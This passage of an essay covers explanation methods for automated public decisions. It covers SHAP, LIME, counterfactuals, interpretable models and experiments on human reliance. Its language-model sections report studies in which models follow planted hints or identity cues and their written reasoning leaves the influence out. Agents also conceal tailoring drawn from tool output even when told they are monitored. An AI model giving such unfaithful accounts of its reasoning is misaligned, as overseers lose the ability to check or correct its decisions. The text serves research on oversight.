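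For the benefit claimant, a small version of LIME could use the four combinations of A and B, halving a combination's weight for each fact that differs from his. The best-fitting sum gives 0.35 to the late report and 0.30 to the move. If all four combinations count equally, the results are 0.30 and 0.25, as in the first Shapley calculation. If the weights fall off very steeply, the results approach 0.45 and 0.40. The developer chooses how steeply the weights fall, but few overseers would know that this was a choice. The fitted sum is also only an approximation, and with the halved weights it puts the claimant at about 0.62 instead of 0.65. With many inputs, LIME has to draw its altered copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a further source of uncertainty.

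LIME can find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know that the accuracy figure didn't show how well the program would classify new posts, and would know how to clean the data.

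For images, LIME greys out patches of the picture and records how the output changes, while other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Either approach can produce a heatmap of the areas that mattered most. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "flute", and they look essentially the same. A heatmap shows which areas affected the output but not how the network interpreted them, and many demonstrations hide this limitation by printing only the heatmap for the correct label.

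An explanation can reveal more easily that a network used the wrong part of an image than that it misread the right part. One network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from a particular kind of machine, and Rudin accepts that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. A heatmap centred on the right lung helps a radiologist much less, because she still doesn't know whether the network responded to a tumour or to a harmless scar.

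### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. The method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the result. In the benefit example, either reporting on time or not moving would have removed the flag. Each changes one fact, so the two counterfactuals are equally good.

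An officer who sees only the explanation about the late report will probably conclude that the claimant should have reported on time. If she sees only the one about the move, she may wonder why moving house should make anyone a suspect, which is much closer to the right question. Seeing both would also show her that the flag needed both facts, which none of the attributions makes clear.

| Method | Late report | Move | What the officer would probably conclude |
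|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference with no risk facts | 0.30 | 0.25 | Both facts matter, lateness slightly more |
| Shapley, reference who had moved | 0.45 | 0 | Lateness explains the flag and the move is irrelevant |
| Removing one fact at a time | 0.45 | 0.40 | Each fact accounts for most of the flag |
| LIME, with weights that halve | 0.35 | 0.30 | Both facts matter, lateness slightly more |
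| Counterfactual on the report | On time: 0.20, no flag | – | He should have reported on time |
| Counterfactual on the move | – | No move: 0.25, no flag | Moving house caused the flag |

Every row describes the model correctly. The claimant's best hope is that the officer thinks to check where the city sent the reminder, but the row that gives the move a zero makes her less likely to do so.

Real systems offer far more than two counterfactuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 for each person in a well-known German credit dataset with 20 inputs. Fewer than half of those that worked for one common type of model also worked for another, even when both models had made the same decision. Whoever runs the search must decide what counts as a small change and which results to show. Researchers have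 started to study the abuse of this freedom, as in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

### What attributions cannot reveal

Overseers and claimants usually want to know what would happen if a fact were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods can fail completely to answer that question. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. In all of these methods, the inputs' shares add up to the gap between the output and the reference output, and in a model where inputs don't interact, each input's share depends only on its own part of the model.

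Suppose somebody uses an attribution to judge whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Let the sensitivity of this test be the lowest rate at which it detects an increase, across all the models that might be in use, and let its specificity be the lowest rate at which it correctly reports no increase. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, which already meets this limit. Without knowing more about the model, the person cannot be sure of doing better.

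The proof works by changing the model's outputs for people whose incomes are very different from the applicant's, while keeping them the same for people like her. The reference cases are among the people whose outputs change. Because the shares must add up to a total that depends partly on the reference cases, these changes alter the share for income, and large enough changes can give it any value. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a raise in her income even though the method assigns income the same share in both.

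The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously and models about as flexible as neural networks, so it does not strictly cover the benefit score, but the same failure appears there on a small scale. When the claimant is compared with the reference who had moved, the move gets a share of zero, even though removing it lowers the score by 0.40 and clears the claimant.

Worst cases may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and some simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. All of the methods give the right answer for linear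 models, which have no interactions between inputs or curved relationships.

SHAP's method of dividing a total among the inputs is mathematically sound, but it isn't designed to predict the effect of changing an input. It can therefore mislead an officer who reads a zero as "this made no difference", as most people would.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs instead. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether any of ten inputs matters, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The benefit score has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so the city could print all of them on a card.

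Two 2026 papers report further negative results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* constructs models in which SHAP assigns zero to the only relevant input and nonzero values to irrelevant ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when inputs rise and fall together, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete. The top-ranked input changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. Benefit data probably contain such inputs, since people who move also miss letters. Retraining could shift a score's weight from the move to the late report with hardly any effect on accuracy, and officers would then see different reasons for the same kind of case.

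*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to the internal features of a language model and compared its rankings with the measured effect of deleting each feature. Most of the apparent agreement disappeared after statistical correction, although the test covered one model and one task.

### When two methods disagree

Professionals who use explanation methods know that the methods conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

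Krishna and colleagues measured this conflict by applying six methods to models trained on tables, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods had less than 10% agreement on which words ranked highest and in what order. On the COMPAS data, which have only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes produced rankings that ran in opposite directions. For images, agreement depended on the size of the area being scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

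Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. The rows of the benefit table differ because they measure different things about the same formula. Organisations should worry about how people settle the conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. When SHAP was one of the options, they picked it two-thirds of the time. If specialists choose by reputation, a benefits officer is unlikely to do better, and in practice she will never see the conflict because her screen shows only one explanation.

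Two papers propose remedies. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which makes the explanations more consistent but does not guarantee that they are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to unreported choices, such as the reference case, and proposes a checklist for reporting them. The checklist seems more useful for supervision. If the city had to write "compared with claimants who had all recently moved" beside the shares, the zero for the move would at least look odd.

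### Explanations from someone with something to hide

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that an organisation could also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Using data on criminal defendants, neighbourhoods and borrowers, they built models that decided purely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. This is possible because both methods test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people, so the model can behave differently on those cases than on real applicants.

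The demonstration shows that concealment is possible, but it doesn't show that lenders or courts practise it. An auditor who compared outcomes by race would have found the bias without looking at the explanations, because the decisions about real people were still biased.

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations can mislead without deliberate tampering. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a company and a group of doctors improving a skin-cancer detector together, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation. The bank would rather have one that nobody can contest. It can try different methods, settings, models and reference data until it finds one, and give a respectable reason for each choice. In one of their examples, changing the reference group moves almost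 all of the attribution from one input to another, as in the benefit calculation. In another, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but gave different explanations for the same person.

An outsider can't easily object to an explanation, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Some researchers now want to automate this testing. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses a language model to look for flaws that the researchers planted in medical models, such as a risk factor whose effect they had reversed. The language model can investigate only by running the medical models.

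The benefits officer's position is less clear. She works for the city and formally wants the same thing as the analysts who chose the explanation method. But if her managers want flags to stand, their position is closer to the bank's than to the skin-cancer company's. The claimant is better protected when the law fixes the form of the explanation in advance. For example, if the city had to list every fact whose change alone would have removed the flag, it could not choose between its two counterfactuals.

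### The case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes (models too complicated or too secret for people to understand) for high-stakes decisions. Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for 10% of people, and the overseer does not know which people those are.

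Even when a simple model closely matches a system's outputs, it can mislead people about the system's reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that never uses race can produce scores that race helps to predict. This argument does not settle whether COMPAS treats Black defendants fairly.

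Her point about outside information matters most for overseers. Suppose the benefits officer learns about the misdirected reminder and decides to disregard the late report. With the formula, the officer sets A to 0 and gets 0.20. With only the first Shapley explanation, she might subtract the late report's 0.30 from 0.65 and get 0.35. Both results are below the city's threshold of 0.50, so the error doesn't change the decision here. With a threshold of 0.30, the subtraction would leave an innocent man flagged.

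Complicated systems are also prone to clerical errors. If staff enter 130 factors on each form and get 1% of entries wrong, roughly 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. A wrong entry among three facts is much easier to notice than one among 130.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The ICO tells organisations to prioritise interpretable models for data about people's behaviour and social characteristics, but accepts that images, speech and video may need opaque ones. Amsterdam followed similar thinking when it built an explainable boosting machine to screen welfare applications.

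### What interpretability costs in accuracy

A common objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes, and a claimant may prefer an unexplained correct decision to a well-explained wrong one. Lundberg and Lee started from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) specifies that complexity helps when the true relationship is complicated and there are enough data to cover it widely.

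Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as income or number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable models brought larger gains because they helped the team find and correct errors in the data. She also wrote that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. One researcher's experience can't establish a general rule, and power grid failures may be easier to predict with interpretable models than fraud is, but she places only a light burden on sellers of black boxes, which is to try an interpretable model.

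Studies of particular fields mostly find that interpretable models are only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, where opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin.

Black-box models for tables of data have improved since Rudin wrote. For years the strongest were boosted trees, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. *TabArena* (2025) ran about 25 million tests of 16 types of model on 51 datasets and found that newer neural networks now match or exceed boosted trees. So do foundation models for small datasets, which developers train in advance and apply to a new table without further training. An interpretable model that equalled the best black box in 2018 may therefore perform worse than the best one today.

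Interpretable models have improved too. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model, built from separate curves like the explainable boosting machine, against about 30 others on a large benchmark. It finished in the top third, which makes it competitive, although several black boxes did better. The paper also reports that the additive structure helps when new cases differ from the training data, as often happens in benefit offices when the rules or the population change.

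Even within this family, more readable models can be less accurate. Koike replaced the jagged charts with simple smooth shapes that a person can check. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and came close to the more complicated ones with pairs. The remaining gap is a fair estimate of how much accuracy is lost by replacing a model that is interpretable only in name with one that somebody could audit.

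Whether a small loss of accuracy matters depends on the overseer as well as the model. If a black box is 92% accurate and its overseer makes as many mistaken overrides as correct ones, the final decisions are also 92% accurate. To do better, a readable model with 90% accuracy would have to help its overseer add more than two percentage points. If she overrides 5% of the right outputs, she must catch more than 65% of the wrong ones, according to the formula from the first section. An overseer who catches only 40%, as in the original example, would leave claimants worse off than they are with the black box.

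None of the tests described here can measure that percentage, which would take experiments on people. Bilodeau and colleagues compared attributions with models, and benchmark studies compare predictions with outcomes, but neither involves an officer with a file and a few minutes to read it. She may agree out of boredom when shown a perfectly faithful formula, yet open the mailing records because a crude explanation happens to mention the move.

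## Whether a language model's stated reasons match what drove its decision

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now screen job applicants, summarise case files and recommend decisions. They can write out their reasons in fluent prose, without a separate explanation method. Suppose the city replaces its score with a language model that reads each claim and writes the benefits officer a note like one from a colleague: "The claimant reported his income late and gave no explanation, so I recommend an investigation."

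The model generates the note word by word, just as it generates the recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the note describes what produced the recommendation. Poor spelling in the claimant's letter may have influenced the recommendation, and the model might have written an equally sensible note for the opposite one.

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer, but this reasoning may not be what caused the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that reasoning is faithful when whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the answer comes straight from the prompt. A reader can't tell which happened from the text, but researchers can alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

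### Planting a cue

The standard test adds a cue that changes the model's answer and then checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) gives a clear version. The researchers start with questions the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep only the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence ÷ all switched answers

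If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the score is 25%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) popularised tests of whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. In one test, the correct answer to every example question was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which were trained to write long chains of thought. When the models used a hint, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both.

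*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, adding a hint that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in 51% of cases. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others, but a doctor reading the explanations that mentioned the hint could have seen where the answer came from.

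The newer models ignored the position of the correct answer, the cue that had influenced Turpin's models, so a result for one cue may not hold for another. Afolabi and colleagues also blacked out, one at a time, the parts of the question that the models had quoted in their reasoning. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but it seems weaker than the hint results, because a sound diagnosis often rests on several findings and can stay the same when one is removed.

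### Hiring, loans and admissions

Real case files seldom contain a line stating the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for more natural influences on seven models' decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Their software made two versions of each application that differed in one factor, such as a sentence about religion, and compared the decisions. They called a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models' reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

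Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants with identical finances and a majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when refusing the loan, but treated the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving it. A loan officer who saw only one of these responses would have read a sensible argument about debt, and would have had to compare the two to see that religion made the difference.

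In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates by about 3 to 5 points and usually did not cite gender. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair, and they warn that changing one factor in an application can accidentally change others. When they instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason, their method caught 85% of the biases. The method can only find factors that a person or another model has proposed testing.

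As with feature attributions, somebody has to run the model on changed inputs, because an overseer can't solve this problem by reading each note more carefully.

The wording of stated reasons can also vary with a candidate's identity. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared hiring rationales for matched résumés. At the senior level, four of five models used a smaller share of adjectives about competence for women than for men. Differences by race had no consistent direction. A recruiter comparing two of these rationales might prefer the man because of the adjectives, even if the model recommends both candidates.

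### When the written steps are informative

The best argument for reading a model's reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this idea on eleven models with two kinds of hint. A simple hint gave the answer, while a complex one gave a calculation that led to it. The models could follow the simple hint without mentioning it, but to use the complex one they usually had to work through the calculation in their reasoning, where a reader could see it.

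A loan or benefit decision is probably closer to the simple hint, since a model can produce a yes or no without a long calculation. Research on mathematics problems is consistent with this. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step, generated 50 continuations from that point, and measured the share that reached the original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share substantially. On easier problems, fewer responses contained any such step. In 61% of its responses, one small model with its reasoning mode on was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards.

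A step's text was also a poor guide to its importance. In one solution, two remarks about checking for a mistake looked alike, but one changed nothing and the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The models were small and were doing mathematics, so the figures don't transfer to benefit claims.

Some models disclose much more than others. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant to the loan, so the overseer at least knows what to test. A rationale that cites religion as a reason for refusal gives the officer good grounds to reopen the file, but she learns very little about whether religion mattered if the rationale doesn't mention it.

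Written reasons are also useful because they contain factual claims that the officer can check, whether or not the reasons are faithful. If, according to the note, the claimant gave no explanation, the officer can look for one.

### How written reasons affect readers

Explanations seem to help readers when they can check the argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation (written reasons or a heatmap). Their confidence rose with the explanation, but their accuracy did not.

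Written reasons helped people much more on logic questions from an American law school admission test. People who saw the reasons were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. They also replaced the AI's wrong answers with correct ones 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large, probably because readers can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line.

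Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately removed that advantage. They asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Converted into the correct and mistaken override rates used earlier, the results were approximately:

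| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected (h) | Right answers rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% |
| Full chain of thought | 45% | 24% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 48% | 35% |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are slightly more favorable than that, because both mainly stopped people from rejecting right answers. Neither helped people catch wrong answers, though, which is an overseer's job. Arguments on both sides look more promising, but with 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, a six-point gain could easily be chance.

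Physicians have more knowledge to check an argument against. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

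Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians spotting the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when the model gave step-by-step reasons, and 25% to 31% of the time when it didn't. The version with reasons was also right more often, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. When the researchers kept only cases where every version was equally right or wrong, the reasons had no significant effect, although this restriction also removed cases where the reasons might have helped most.

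Some systems support their reasons with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others.

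When the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who thought no source supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have judged the sources more generously. Still, a benefits officer could make the same mistake if the note cited a real rule about late reports that did not apply to misdirected reminders.

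Training and longer explanations do not reliably protect physicians from flawed AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed ChatGPT advice reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that the AI helped physicians much less when its answers were biased, and that adding step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. Fluent prose may make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

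### Logs for systems that act in several steps

Some language models now work as agents that search for documents, use other software and take actions before or after making a recommendation. In this role, their stated reasons are even less complete. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, placed the same text signalling a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. When the answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to state the decision to tailor it if the text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

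A benefits agent would get much of its information from retrieved documents, so an overseer needs a record of those documents that doesn't depend on the model's account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable chain from source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. The city's decision log would need at least the following.

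| Entry | What the log holds | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The instructions and claim file exactly as the model received them | Whether the file was complete |
| Documents retrieved | The search terms and copies of the results | Whether the reminder letter was among them |
| Tools called | Each request and its result, such as an address lookup | Which address the system used |
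| Model version | The version and settings | Which model to rerun |
| Actions taken | Each action and its time, such as a suspended payment | What happened to the claimant |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what their screen showed | Whether a person agreed before the payment stopped |

Suppose the agent's note reads, "I checked the claimant's correspondence and found no reason for the delay." The log might show that the agent searched only under his new address and got no results. The officer would then know to search under the old one. If the log contained no search at all, she would know that the note was false. The log is more reliable than the note because the software that carries out each search or payment can record it at the time. The log loses this advantage if the city lets the model write it.

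A reviewer can't tell from a log of actions what influenced the recommendation. The log can show that the agent retrieved the reminder letter, but the letter may not have affected the recommendation. To find out, the reviewer can run the case several times with the letter and several times without it, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. If the provider has withdrawn the model version named in the log, the reviewer can still establish what the agent did but can no longer test whether the letter mattered.

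## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. To test whether explanations help, researchers usually assign volunteers at random to groups that judge the same cases. One group decides alone, one sees a model's advice, and one sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can compare the groups' accuracy.

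To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment must compare advice alone with advice plus an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model that explained its answers. But the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it every time, and an explanation that merely persuaded them to copy it would have looked like a success.

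Many researchers therefore aim for "complementary performance", where the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone.

### The pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people sorted cases into categories, for example by deciding whether a borrower would repay or a mushroom was edible.

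| Advice with an explanation, compared with | Difference in accuracy (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Advice alone, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Advice alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

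A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If it were 10 percentage points, about two-thirds of people would score within 10 points of the average. Advice with an explanation would then raise accuracy by about 5 points over working unaided (0.52 standard deviations), and by about 1 point over advice alone (0.09), or nine more right decisions per thousand. A typical person with advice and an explanation would do better than about 70% of people working unaided, but better than only 54% of people with advice alone. If explanations had no effect, the 54% figure would be 50%.

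Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, mainly by how well it documented the random assignment and whether it dropped participants afterwards. The advantage over advice alone was 0.05 (not statistically significant) in the studies with the lowest risk and 0.28 in the four with the highest. Without those four, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is just short of statistical significance.

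An average this close to zero could still mean that explanations help a great deal in some settings and do harm in others. Haag found that five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between studies, and that removing them left the average at 0.10. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier estimated the average at 0.07 from nine articles, with an interval wide enough to include a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. Haag's analysis used three times as many articles and produced a narrower interval around a similar estimate.

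On average, the differences between types of explanation are no larger than chance would produce, but some individual experiments do find a difference. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide loan applications. Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy and feature attributions did not, although participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand. Much of the benefit seems to have come from people following the model more readily when it was right.

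That pattern would be hard to see in the pooled figures because they measure only accuracy. If an explanation lowered the mistaken override rate of the first section's overseer from 5% to 4%, accuracy would rise by 0.9 percentage points even if she caught no more errors. That is about as large as Haag's average gain under the assumption above.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments on tasks where the model was about as accurate as people, so each could correct the other's mistakes. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who received the model's advice also saw how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an answer to a logic question.

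On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model scored 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the model's confidence score, and 88% when the model also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. Participants had a reason to try on the reviews, because they earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the model.

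Bansal and colleagues compared cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw the model's answer explained overrode it less often in both cases. They were therefore more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed little. Book reviews were a partial exception, since people with explanations did better on the model's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were obvious to people working alone, and participants may have learned to distrust the model after seeing a few.

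Higher-quality explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked the highlighted passages by hand, and the display added a counter-argument whenever the model was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but they were not significantly more accurate. An organisation that judged the explanations by asking staff whether they liked them would have wrongly concluded that they improved decisions.

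An explanation may also have opposing effects on the same person. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, gave 200 people a price-judging task with or without feature attributions. The attributions directly reduced the number of times that consulting the AI did harm. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them more inclined to hold it responsible, both of which increased that number. The shift in responsibility is awkward for laws that appoint an overseer partly so that someone will answer for the decision.

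### A formula in plain view

Interpretable models might help more, since the overseer sees the real calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants across four experiments. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, much as the benefit score does. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

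People who saw a formula with just two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at deciding when to follow it. One test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower, more typical American prices gave the same result.

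Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the visible formula essentially disappeared. The experiments count against assuming that a readable formula makes an overseer more alert. The benefits officer may look at 0.30AB, confirm that the claimant meets both conditions, and feel that she has checked the flag. The experiments do not refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, much of which concerns finding errors in data and combining a score with outside facts.

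### Whether anyone reads them

Explanations can improve decisions only if people look at them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) assumed that people would when they designed the experiments in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then after seeing the AI's suggestion. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Across the experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 44.8% of cases.

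The 87% figure probably overstates the problem. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen, and the researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well. People spent nearly twice as long on the suggestion when it contradicted them. They seem to have treated the explanation as something to consult when they disagreed with the AI, which is sensible but means they would rarely notice an error they shared with it.

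Getting people to spend longer on explanations did not solve this either. People took about four times as long with written explanations as with none, and were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues found that, among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched in 76.7% of disagreements where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell when the AI was right.

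### Answers that people can check

The clearest example of explanations improving decisions comes from a maze task, which is very different from the work of a benefit office. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained each answer by highlighting a path, which ran through a wall when the answer was wrong.

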